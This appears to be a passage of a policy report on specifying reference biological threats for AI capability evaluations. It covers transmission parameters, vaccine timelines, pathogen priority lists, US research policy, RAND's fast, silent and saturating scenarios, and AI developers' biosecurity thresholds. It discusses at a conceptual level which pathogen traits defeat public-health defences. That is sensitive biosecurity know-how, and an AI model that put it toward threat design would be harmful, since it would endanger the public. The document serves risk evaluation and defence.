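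Fraser and colleagues handle delay in the same way, redefining θ as the share of infections that happen before a patient is isolated, whatever the cause of the delay. Even after waits had become much shorter during the 2003 outbreak in Hong Kong, patients still took two days or more to go into hospital. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* includes diagnosis in the reproduction number by weighting each day's infectiousness by the chance that the patient is still undiagnosed.

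A good test can also reduce transmission before symptoms, which isolation alone can't do. Thompson and colleagues point to mass testing during COVID-19, which found infected people who felt well. In the Sedge fever example, if isolation continued as before, testing would have to prevent a little over half of presymptomatic transmission to bring R below 1. That would be hard because officials would have to test a large part of the population repeatedly.

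Rapid tests are usually cheaper and quicker than laboratory tests, but they miss more infections. In a model of COVID-19 testing, *Five approaches to the suppression of SARS-CoV-2 without intensive social distancing* found a sharp boundary between success and failure, which depended on how long results took and how long they remained valid. Near such a boundary, a slightly slower laboratory could turn a small outbreak into a large one. The description of a reference threat should therefore include the speed and accuracy of any existing test.

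The longest delay may come before anyone knows there is an outbreak. Adalja and colleagues note that doctors routinely diagnose "pneumonia" or "sepsis" and treat it without identifying the microbe responsible. This is sensible when identifying the microbe wouldn't change the treatment, but it means a new disease can go unnoticed among familiar ones. At the start of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, health workers mistook the disease for cholera, which delayed the response by months. The study recommends that selected hospitals around the world routinely identify the causes of severe infections.

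The harm from delay depends on how quickly infections double. Fraser and colleagues approximate the doubling time as 0.69 times the average time between one infection and the next, divided by (R0 − 1). Once control measures are in place, R replaces R0 in the formula. With perfect isolation, Sedge fever has an R of 1.5. If an average of five days separates one infection from the next, infections double about every seven days.

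At that rate, infections double four more times if the response starts 28 days later, growing 16-fold from, for example, 100 to 1,600. A team that could have traced everyone's contacts in the first week may be unable to do so by the fifth, and Thompson and colleagues warn that containment can become infeasible once cases exceed the capacity for testing or tracing. Each week saved in noticing the outbreak, confirming cases or starting the response halves the number of infections officials must handle.

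Like the rounds of Tarn fever in the previous section, this calculation holds only while growth stays exponential. If infections kept doubling every week for 300 days, one infection would become about eight trillion, roughly a thousand times the world's population. The factor of 16 is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of a delay only when the delay comes in the first weeks.

### Vaccines, drugs and the 100 Days Mission

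Countermeasures can also be missing because they are still in development or have not been distributed. If a vaccine takes a year to develop, no one can receive it during that year, and people who need it still go without if the doses stay in a warehouse.

The harm a disease does before a vaccine is available depends on how much other measures slow its spread. If infections double every seven days, they increase about 20,000-fold in 100 days. If isolation, testing and other measures lengthen the doubling time to 28 days, infections increase about 12-fold over the same period. Spread before symptoms makes these measures less effective, so it makes the lack of a vaccine more serious. An evaluator who scores the two traits separately and adds the scores would miss this interaction.

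In 2021 the Group of Seven set up the 100 Days Mission to shorten the wait for tests, treatments and vaccines. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) lists three goals to meet within 100 days of a threat being identified: accurate rapid tests approved for use wherever patients receive care, a first set of treatments with emergency authorisation and ready to deploy, and a vaccine with emergency authorisation and ready for production at scale.

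The 100 days begin when someone identifies the threat, and by then the disease may have spread unnoticed for weeks. For vaccines, they end when production is ready to expand, well before the population is vaccinated. Defining a reference threat on the assumption that people will be protected by day 100 therefore overstates the mission's goals.

Faster vaccines could still save many lives. Europa Press' *Distribuir la vacuna de la Covid-19 100 días después de secuenciar* (2026) reports an estimate that 8 million more people could have survived if worldwide distribution of a COVID-19 vaccine had begun 100 days after scientists sequenced the virus. A commission set up by the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet* modelled a hypothetical influenza pandemic. According to Africanews' *Fairer vaccine sharing could save millions in next pandemic, study finds* (2026), faster vaccine development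 reduced deaths in the model from 58.5 million to 23.9 million.

In the same model, sharing vaccines by population rather than by ability to pay saved a further 2.7 million lives, though deaths in high-income countries rose from about 2.4 million to 3.9 million. Greater public confidence in vaccines prevented another 1.9 million deaths. These numbers come from a hypothetical outbreak and depend on its assumptions. On this evidence, speed matters most, but a vaccine can protect people in some countries much more than in others.

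The secretariat that tracks the mission concluded in January 2026 that its 100-day goal is "not yet achievable in many areas". Treatments are a particular weakness, with few candidates reaching the middle stages of clinical trials and several programmes paused or closed. *When the next global health crisis strikes, will we be ready*, a Devex opinion article co-written by the mission's chair, acknowledges that the world still can't guarantee safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days.

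An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested the system in 2026. In August, two staff members at CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, reviewed the response in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026). They report that the international emergency declaration came 12 days after the World Health Organization received the first reports of cases, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic. CEPI issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, and the first trial participants received doses 80 days after the first reported case.

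That is a large improvement, but a first dose in an early trial only begins human testing, and authorisation and large-scale production come later. At day 100 the outbreak was still growing. Conditions were also fairly favourable in one respect, since scientists already knew the virus family well and had experience making vaccines against a related virus. An evaluator shouldn't assume that the response to an unfamiliar disease would be as fast.

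### Why high case fatality is not enough

Total deaths from a disease depend on how many people it infects as well as the fraction of them who die. Public discussion of dangerous diseases often focuses on that fraction, which can be misleading for a worst-case threat.

Suppose Marl fever kills 60% of patients and Sedge fever kills 1%. Under the 80% isolation in the table, Marl fever has an R of 0.84, so an outbreak that starts with 100 cases ends after about 625 infections and 375 deaths. If Sedge fever eventually infects a third of a country of 60 million people, it kills 200,000, more than 500 times as many as Marl fever.

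Adalja and colleagues similarly conclude that a global catastrophe does not require an especially high case fatality, citing the 1918 pandemic, for which they report a figure of 2.5%. One common explanation is that a microbe that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of people to infect. They accept this for microbes that depend closely on one host species, but not for those that also survive in the environment.

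Thompson and colleagues note that severe or distinctive symptoms make cases easier to find and give people a stronger reason to follow public-health advice. A disease that feels like a cold to most people has neither effect, even if it kills a small minority.

A deadly disease can still spread widely if severe illness comes late, because people who feel well for a long time can infect others throughout that period. HIV is the clearest example. Fraser and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of its transmission happened before the symptoms of AIDS appeared, and judged that isolation and contact tracing based on those symptoms would have done little to stop the early pandemic. Some deadly diseases do die out on their own, but an evaluator should not assume that they all will.

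Case fatality also depends partly on medical care. If hospitals run out of oxygen or beds, more patients die of the same disease. A harm floor that counts only deaths would also leave out lasting damage to health and fertility, which Adalja and colleagues include among the ways an infection could become catastrophic.

### Why a reference threat needs a date

A new vaccine doesn't change R0, because R0 is defined for a population in which nobody is immune. Most of the other facts that make a threat severe can change within a few years, for better or worse.

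The Johns Hopkins study stated in 2018 that no highly effective vaccines were on the market against respiratory RNA viruses, the class it considered most worrying. This was an overstatement, since measles belongs to that class and has an excellent vaccine, but it was a fair summary of the gap that concerned the study. Within three years, hundreds of millions of people had received new vaccines against COVID-19, so an evaluator who copied the 2018 statement into a reference threat today would be using outdated information.

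Defences can also get worse. In 2025 the United States closed two research programmes, one for new vaccines and treatments and one for antiviral drugs, and cancelled 22 projects based on mRNA, the technology behind several COVID-19 vaccines. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat valued the mRNA cuts at $500 million, though this was probably the contracts' maximum possible value. Several European governments also cut spending on global health research. The US government is among the three largest funders for every priority disease the secretariat tracks, so its cuts can delay countermeasures worldwide.

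Funding for technologies that can be adapted to many diseases rose by 21% in the 2024 financial year, before the American cuts. In August 2026 the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) announced a study, with CEPI and the research institute RAND Europe, of how defence and health agencies could work together on the 100 Days Mission. But the secretariat that publishes the mission's yearly scorecard is due to close in March 2027. If nobody takes over the scorecard, evaluators will lose one of the few regular public measurements of how long countermeasures would take.

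Some defences decay because nobody uses them. In September 2026, Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, argued that vaccine factories must keep producing in normal times. "You cannot simply turn on a dormant factory during an emergency," he said, according to CNA's *Singapore to support mRNA flu vaccine pilot to strengthen pandemic preparedness*. Defences can also weaken because microbes change. Thompson and colleagues recall that new variants of the COVID-19 virus made some antibody treatments less effective and created a need for booster vaccines.

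For Tarn fever, a dated description might read: "As of October 2026, there is no authorised vaccine, and developers would need at least a year to supply one widely. Laboratories can confirm a case in two days. Isolation prevents about 80% of transmission after symptoms." Readers can check and revise each of these sentences, which they can't do with "There are no defences against Tarn fever" because they don't know whether "defences" means vaccines, tests or isolation, or when the claim was true.

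The description also needs a rule for when to update it. A yearly review seems reasonable, with an earlier one if regulators authorise a treatment or a government closes a major programme. Until the world has met the 100-day vaccine target for an unfamiliar disease, an evaluator should base the expected wait for a vaccine on the delays in recent outbreaks, with a longer delay as the pessimistic case.

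The date of a threat description also affects comparisons between AI models. Suppose a company tests one model in 2026 and a more capable one in 2028, after a Tarn fever vaccine has become widely available. The company may find a lower risk in the second assessment even though the newer model gives more help, because the vaccine has made the threat less severe. AI may itself contribute to that change. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat expects it to speed up the design of vaccines and drugs while also creating new biological risks. To separate the change in the model from the change in the threat, the company can assess both models against the 2026 description, then reassess the newer model against the updated one.

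## Agent lists, definitions and scenarios

An evaluator can turn these traits into a reference threat by listing particular agents, by writing a definition that any agent might meet, or by describing a scenario in which a disease faces stated defences. Officials and researchers wrote most of the existing examples for other purposes, such as deciding which medicines to stockpile or which experiments to fund. An evaluator who borrows one needs to know its original purpose.

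### The CDC's bioterrorism categories

The best-known list dates from June 1999, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked experts in infectious disease, intelligence and law enforcement which agents the country should prepare for first. *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002) describes four criteria: how much illness and death an agent could cause; its potential to reach a large population, including by spreading from person to person; public fear and the civil disruption that might follow; and the need for special preparations, such as stockpiles, better surveillance or new tests.

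The experts read through existing lists of agents and picked out those they thought most threatening, using what Rotz and colleagues call subjective assessments. CDC staff looked for objective indicators for each criterion only after the meeting. They rated the agents on these indicators and put each one in category A, B or C based on an overall evaluation of its four ratings. Another group could repeat the ratings fairly easily but would struggle to repeat the first selection, partly because some participants had also seen classified intelligence.

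The group considered genetically engineered agents but left them out, because nobody could predict what they would be like or say how hospitals should prepare for them. It also had no information on which agents an attacker was more likely to use, so the categories rank agents by their consequences and leave out likelihood. Rotz and colleagues accepted that small attacks might be more likely than large ones, but argued that health agencies still had to prepare for large ones.

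These were sensible choices for an agency that had to buy medicines and train laboratories, but they make the categories a poor reference threat for AI. Public fear matters to a health agency, but it is weak evidence of how many people a model might help someone to harm. The top category also includes diseases that do not pass between people, which is reasonable for stocking drugs but unhelpful if the harm floor is a million deaths. The list is also no use to an evaluator worried about newly designed agents.

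Rotz and colleagues did not intend the categories to be a permanent ranking of danger. They wrote that the categories "should not be considered definitive", and that an agent's priority should fall once the country had enough vaccine and better tests for it.

### From single agents to families

*Pathogens prioritization* (2024), the most recent prioritisation by the World Health Organization (WHO), reports a review of 1,652 pathogens by more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries. The pathogens came from 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria, and a separate expert group reviewed each family. According to WHO's agenda for a meeting that May, each group first decided whether the family contained any pathogen that could cause a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal status WHO gives to an outbreak that threatens several countries. It then proposed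 prototype pathogens, well-studied members of a family that researchers can use to learn about the rest. A committee that included the groups' chairs reviewed the results across all the families.

Researchers work with families because they cannot know which member will cause the next outbreak. Learning how to make a vaccine against the prototype should give them a head start on its relatives, including undiscovered ones. Richard Hatchett, the head of CEPI, said the strategy should help the world respond to unforeseen variants and unknown threats.

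It is still a list, though a broader one. Naomi Forrester-Soto, one of the scientists who contributed, called it reasonable given current knowledge, but said in Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn* (2024) that "we have almost never predicted the next pathogen to emerge". *The four pillars*, an essay on defending against catastrophic biological threats, argues that no list of threats can be exhaustive when the adversary is human and determined, so defences have to be general. Both points give AI evaluators reason not to use any list, whether of agents or of families, as the sole standard. A list can still serve as a check, since a definition that excludes everything public health experts worry about is probably wrong.

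WHO's threshold also differs from a harm floor. An international emergency is a legal status that depends on cross-border risk and the need for a coordinated response. WHO has declared emergencies over outbreaks that killed far fewer people than a bad influenza season. A pathogen family can be very important for vaccine research even if none of its members could kill a million people.

### How the scores are made

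*Scoping review on the prioritisation of high-consequence infectious pathogens for research preparedness* (Pulik, Sadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 priority lists published between 2018 and 2024. Most of the groups that made the lists followed similar steps. They drew up candidates, chose and weighted criteria, scored each pathogen and added up the weighted scores. Eight of the 11 exercises that computed a result used a weighted sum.

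The review gives several reasons for caution about how objective this routine is. The weights varied between exercises. Seven exercises used the same CDC method for diseases that pass between animals and people, and most often gave the greatest weight to severity or transmissibility. A WHO exercise on drug-resistant bacteria gave more weight to preparedness. In some exercises the same people may have set the weights and scored the pathogens, which would let a specialist favour a familiar disease twice.

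Almost every group then discussed the results before settling the final list, and Pulik and colleagues found that this discussion tended to override the scores. This is not obviously bad, since experts may notice that a formula has produced a silly answer. But a reader who sees a table of scores will assume that the scores decided the outcome. The reviewers also judged that none of the methods could be reproduced from what the groups had published.

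A formula can give a wrong result even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose an evaluator scores two invented pathogens, X and Y, from 0 to 3 on each of four traits. For spread, 0 means the disease does not pass between people, 1 means chains of infection die out by themselves, 2 means the disease spreads unless patients are isolated, and 3 means it spreads even if they are.

| Trait | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
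| Lethality | 3 | 1 |
| Spread | 0 | 3 |
| Missing tests | 3 | 2 |
| Missing treatments | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 8 |

The sum ranks X first, although X cannot cause a pandemic. Y kills a much smaller share of its patients but could reach most of the world, so Y should rank above X if the harm floor is a million deaths.

Adding the scores lets a high score on one trait make up for a low score on another, but lethality cannot make up for a complete lack of spread, at least when the floor is this high. The two kinds of missing defence also account for half of the available points, so an agent can score well mostly because it has received little medical attention.

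Changing the weights does not really solve the problem. Y scores higher, by 11 to 9, if the evaluator doubles the weight on spread, but X scores higher, by 12 to 9, if they double the weight on lethality instead. With the other weights left at 1, Y scores higher than X once the weight on spread exceeds four thirds. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every score, disagree slightly about one weight, and name different threats as the worst case.

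The evaluator could also multiply the scores. *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* describes an EU formula that multiplies mortality by measures of spread, then subtracts an amount for existing drugs and vaccines. Multiplying all four scores in the example gives X 0 and Y 12, which is the right order. But a disease that scores 3 for lethality, spread and lack of treatments would also get 0 if a good test existed, even though the test would not make an untreatable pandemic harmless.

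A simpler option is to require a minimum score of 2 for spread before adding up the scores, which excludes X whatever the weights are. The minimum has to be based on the harm floor, though. Under California's floor of 50 deaths or serious injuries, X may well be the more relevant of the two, and a rule that excluded it would be a mistake. An evaluator who uses a minimum should therefore publish it alongside the harm floor it is based on.

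### The US definition and its replacement

A definition can cover agents missing from a list because it states what makes any agent count. Until recently, US policy on risky research supplied a definition that many people in biosecurity used. The 2024 policy on "Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential" defined a "pathogen with pandemic potential" as one that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and would probably cause at least moderate disease. This is a reasonable outline of a reference threat, though it includes no numbers.

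The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy and contains no definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. An evaluator who cites "the US definition" in late 2026 should say that it comes from the superseded 2024 policy, though its wording may still be useful.

The new policy instead defines a kind of research. Work with a biological agent is "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, or harder to detect or treat. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund research that meets both conditions. Research that might meet them can go ahead if an independent panel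 concludes that it does not.

The second condition is where the policy comes closest to setting a minimum level of harm. It covers substantial damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, such as a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. The policy gives no number of deaths, so a careful reader could decide that an outbreak in one city qualifies, or that only a national crisis does.

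The US government is more precise about probability. It says research "has the potential" for an outcome when relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. AI evaluators could usefully adopt this definition, since people who argue about whether a model "could" help with a threat often have very different probabilities in mind.

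Officials present the change as a move away from lists, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) similarly describes the earlier rules as built around a limited list of pathogens. This is true of much of the old system, but it already defined a pathogen with pandemic potential by its traits. The more important change for an AI evaluator is that the new definition describes experiments rather than pathogens. A reference threat has to describe the thing that might do harm, so the new definition cannot be used unchanged.

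The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents with software, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine AI and biology, which suggests that officials are aware of the gap. For now, the policy offers little guidance for assessing AI design tools.

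The policy is dated 20 July 2026, though NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives its release date as 28 July. Its deadlines run from 20 July. Federal agencies have until 18 October to set up the independent panel, until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, and until mid-January 2027 to write the new terms into their grants. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research stays in place until the guidance and the review system are ready. As of October 2026, there is no body of decisions to show how reviewers will interpret the vaguer words in the policy's definition.

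### Fast, silent and saturating threats

A scenario describes the disease and the response together. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, sets out three scenarios. In the fast scenario, a lethal airborne disease spreads rapidly from person to person. In the silent scenario, an airborne disease infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. In the saturating scenario, the pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, so people can catch it without contact with an infected person.

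The researchers chose the three because each defeats a different defence:

| Scenario | Defence under most strain | What RAND proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Protective equipment and other countermeasures | Stockpile reusable respirators and air-cleaning equipment for essential workers |
| Silent | Detection | The same, plus daily genetic sequencing of airport wastewater and volunteers' nasal swabs |
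| Saturating | Countermeasures, including shelter | Build and test protected spaces and full-body suits |

R0 and θ describe transmission between people, so they leave out the saturating case. If the environment is the source of infection, an evaluator could know both numbers exactly and still not know how far the disease would reach.

Patel and colleagues pair a near-worst disease with a near-best response. They assume that every infection is fatal, but also that doctors recognise the threat at the first death, governments act at once, the public complies fully, and a vaccine reaches the whole US population 130 days later. Assuming a near-best response lets them isolate whether the country has the right equipment. If huge numbers of people still die under these conditions, better leadership alone would not be enough.

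In their calculation for the fast scenario, they estimate that about 16 million Americans do work that the country cannot do without, such as supplying power, food and water. They aim to keep more than half of these workers from being incapacitated. They use a doubling time of 3.43 days, an estimate from the Chinese province of Hubei in early 2020, after the strict lockdowns began. Starting from one infection, reaching 8 million takes log₂(8,000,000), or about 22.9, doublings, which is 79 days at 3.43 days each.

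The vaccine would therefore arrive at least 51 days too late, even if its development started with the first infection. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With a doubling time of six days, the same formula gives about 138 days, and the vaccine might just arrive first. The researchers say that the model is very simple, that 50% is an arbitrary target, and that they are not confident a pathogen with these characteristics is biologically plausible.

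RAND justifies the severe assumptions as a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected lorry. A respirator that protects against the worst airborne disease also protects against milder ones. But this reasoning does not apply when evaluators use RAND's scenarios to test AI models, because a model that gives no help with a near-worst threat may still help with a milder one that kills a million people. If the near-worst threat is biologically impossible, no model can make it more likely, and every model will pass the test.

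Assuming a near-best response causes a similar problem. Many outbreaks would be disastrous only because governments reacted late or people ignored advice, and some of these would look manageable under RAND's assumptions. For an AI evaluation, it seems better to keep the three categories but replace RAND's assumed disease and response with a disease that experts consider plausible and a response like those countries have actually managed.

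### The earlier "wildfire" and "stealth" distinction

RAND's fast and silent cases build on *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), which described two ways a pandemic might bring down a society. A "wildfire" pandemic is visibly lethal and contagious enough to infect most essential workers while everyone else stays at home. A "stealth" pandemic spreads with mild symptoms or none and causes severe harm years later.

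In the wildfire case, Gopal and colleagues think that fear could do as much damage as infection. If power station staff believe that going to work will kill them and their families, they may stay at home even while cases are falling, and the power fails just as it would if they were ill. RAND's researchers deliberately assume in their fast scenario that nobody misses work out of fear. Both assumptions are defensible, but they lead to different specifications. In the wildfire case, protective equipment has to work and workers also have to trust it.

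Gopal and colleagues doubt that vaccines could arrive in time. COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to reach a billion people, while the Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans within 100 days of its discovery. This comparison is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence that societies would collapse, since Omicron was far less deadly than the disease Gopal and colleagues describe, and nobody has observed how a modern country behaves in a wildfire pandemic.

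The first need in a stealth pandemic is early warning, because there would be no sick patients to prompt a response. Gopal and colleagues propose sequencing genetic material from many sources to find unfamiliar microbes as they spread. They also note a political problem that a list of traits would leave out. Scientists might detect the microbe and still fail to persuade a government to close schools over a disease that has not put anyone in hospital. Their other proposals include research into treatments for people already infected, and cleaner indoor air.

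A stealth disease has a θ close to 1, whereas a wildfire pandemic might have a moderate θ and still spread faster than the response could contain it. If an evaluator averaged the two into a single "pandemic threat", the resulting disease would not properly test either kind of defence.

### Checks for a definition

Four checks can expose most of the weaknesses described so far, and they apply to lists and scenarios as well as definitions.

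The first is clarity. The evaluator can give several experts the text and a set of invented diseases, ask each expert separately which diseases qualify, and compare their answers. If they disagree about half of the diseases, the text needs to be clearer. Experts would probably disagree about which diseases have "significant negative societal consequences" and agree about which ones fit RAND's numerical assumptions.

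The text also needs a date and a rule for revising it, for the reasons given in the previous section. The CDC group served the same purpose by saying what would change an agent's priority. The US government has committed to reviewing its policy at least every four years, which is slow when a new vaccine or AI model can appear within months.

The third check is whether the definition matches the harm floor. The definition should cover only diseases that could reach the floor, and it should include every disease that clearly could. X fails the first requirement when the floor is a million deaths. A definition that required spread between people would fail the second when the floor is 50 deaths.

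The last is stability. If the evaluator used weights, they can double and halve each one in turn and see whether the top threat changes. They can do the same with any score that experts disagreed about. A scenario has no weights, so the evaluator can vary its main assumptions instead, as with the doubling time above. A result that changes can still be useful, but the evaluator should report the whole range and the assumption the conclusion depends on.

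### One reference threat or several

One reference threat is enough when there is one decision to make, one harm floor, and no other plausible threat above that floor that would change the decision. Suppose a company uses Tarn fever as its standard for deciding whether to withhold a chatbot that might help someone cause a pandemic. A second respiratory disease with a slightly higher case fatality rate would add very little to the assessment, because the same skills and safeguards would matter for both.

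The company needs a second threat, such as a poison or a disease like X, if it also has a lower floor. It needs another if it wants to cover both fast and silent diseases and has reason to think its model might help with one more than the other. A biological design tool may also need a different reference threat from a chatbot. The saturating case is worth including if experts the company consults find it plausible, since neither of the other two can substitute for it.

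Testing for more threats is not always better, because each one needs its own tests and experts, and each test can raise a false alarm. If a company runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The company should therefore decide before testing which results, alone or together, would change its decision, and leave out any threat whose results could not affect it. Patel and colleagues note that even their three scenarios do not cover every kind of catastrophic biological threat, so the company should also state which threats it left out, however many it includes.

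## Known and novel threats in developers' thresholds

AI companies usually define capability thresholds by the threats they worry about and the people a model might help. Anthropic and OpenAI both pair known threats with people who have basic training, and novel threats with more capable people. Google DeepMind doesn't separate known from novel threats. The exact wording of a threshold can determine which models need stronger safeguards.

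### Basic training and known weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's reports on models refer to the lower of the policy's two biological thresholds as CB-1. It covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

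The definition is clearest about the actor. A civil engineer with no laboratory experience would qualify. The kind of weapon is less clear, since the heading limits the threshold to "non-novel" weapons but the definition under it doesn't use the word. Anthropic attaches no numbers to "significantly" or "catastrophic". It also gives no baseline for this threshold, so an evaluator has to decide whether to compare the help with what someone could do with a search engine, an older chatbot or no tools.

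The nearest equivalent to CB-1 in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the "High" threshold. A model reaches it if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background, so the civil engineer who qualifies under CB-1 may not qualify here. OpenAI expects such a model to make terrorist attacks with "known reference-class threats" more likely and more frequent, but it doesn't describe the reference class.

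Neither company specifies how many novices must benefit. Suppose 1,000 people with science degrees try a harmless laboratory exercise, and 10 succeed alone while 30 succeed with a chatbot. An evaluator could conclude that the typical novice still can't do the exercise, since 97% fail even with the chatbot, or could count 20 additional successes, which triples the success rate. Counting additional successes seems closer to Anthropic's thinking. Even a small rise in the success rate matters if there are enough users, and Anthropic explained when it updated its policy in May 2025 that its threat models at this level involve large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model.

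A commentary on OpenAI's policy, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that biological misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light first and the company can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for poisons, where an attacker would have to work up to harming many people. It is much less reassuring for a contagious disease, because the first misuse anyone notices may be the outbreak itself, and withdrawing the model would not stop it.

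### Well-resourced teams and novel weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that can replace the "scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for all the work that would otherwise require recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists", from designing an agent to deploying it.

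Footnotes explain much of what the threshold means. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and a "small number" of specialists might be hundreds. The weapons are those that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". By the estimates given earlier, that means at least 7 million deaths or trillions of dollars in lost output, though Anthropic doesn't specify which consequences count.

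Substituting for a specialist is a different standard from helping. Suppose a team has a 1% chance of success on its own, 20% with a specialist and 8% with a model. The model makes success eight times as likely, but it adds only 7 of the 19 percentage points that the specialist would add. Most readers would probably conclude that it has not replaced the specialist and so stays below CB-2. If the model raised the chance to 15%, readers might reasonably disagree about whether it had. The model must also cover the whole process, because a team that still needed a specialist for one part of the work would still have to recruit somebody.

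The definition also includes the factual claim that expertise is the main barrier. If practical skill or equipment held such teams back more, evaluators would struggle to apply the threshold, because a model could supply all the missing expertise without helping them much.

A model can reach OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", by enabling an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to "a novel CDC Class A biological agent", or, when connected to tools and equipment, by producing a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The second route includes some known agents, so Critical isn't purely a threshold for novel threats.

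The CDC comparison is poor because the CDC's experts left engineered agents out of their categories, and their top category includes diseases that don't pass between people. OpenAI adds its own description, "high mortality, ease of transmission", and says that such a threat could cause millions of deaths with few safeguards available to society. Evaluators would do better to use that description than the CDC label.

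### Google's reference scenarios

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches this level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in "reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. In April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.

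In the phrase "expected harm at severe scale", severity could apply to the total harm or to each attack. A thousand additional attacks that kill ten people each and a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million both add 10,000 expected deaths. Both count if severity applies to the total, but only the larger attack counts if it applies to each attack. The tracked level's wording suggests severity per attack, but Google could easily clarify this with a worked example.

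The reference scenarios come closest to a reference threat in the sense used here, but the threshold itself doesn't describe them. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it estimated harm using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked level but criticised the company for relying on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". That criticism matters a good deal because outsiders would need to see the scenarios to understand what the threshold means.

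| Threshold | Actor | Kind of threat | Scale of harm | Comparison without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Non-novel | Catastrophic, no number | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Novel | COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Tools available in 2021 |
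| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone | Novel, or regulated if the model works alone | Potentially millions dead | Not stated for this level |
| Google DeepMind, tracked | Low- to medium-resourced actors | No distinction | Significant but not severe | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, critical | Low- to medium-resourced actors | No distinction | Severe, no number | No generative AI |

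The actors are harder to compare than they look in the table, because Google defines them by resources, while the other companies define their lower-level actors by training. A wealthy person who left school at sixteen might fit Google's definition but not OpenAI's.

The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. Suppose a team completes 30% of a harmless planning task without generative AI, 45% with the best models of 2023 and 60% with a new model. The uplift is 30 percentage points under Google's comparison, which uses no generative AI as the baseline, and 15 under Anthropic's, which uses the 2023 models. All three companies benefit from fixing the baseline at a past date, because a developer that compared each model only with the one before it could find a small gain every time and miss a large total gain.

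However, once a model has reached a capability level, Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the comparison again changes over time. If a rival already offers similar abilities with weaker safeguards, a single release probably adds little risk. But if two companies both reason this way, each can justify a weakly protected model by pointing to the other's.

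### The change to CB-2 in version 3.3

Anthropic has changed the actor in its higher threshold more than once. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to its log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that by that spring the threshold focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Version 3.3, effective from 26 May 2026, introduced the current standard of replacing a world-leading specialist.

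In the log, Anthropic says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In its report on the model Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and said its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

ConductAtlas objects that Anthropic made this judgement unilaterally and reused its old arguments without repeating the analyses. Regulators or outside reviewers might see the change differently. The objection is about procedure, and ConductAtlas doesn't identify any model whose result would have changed.

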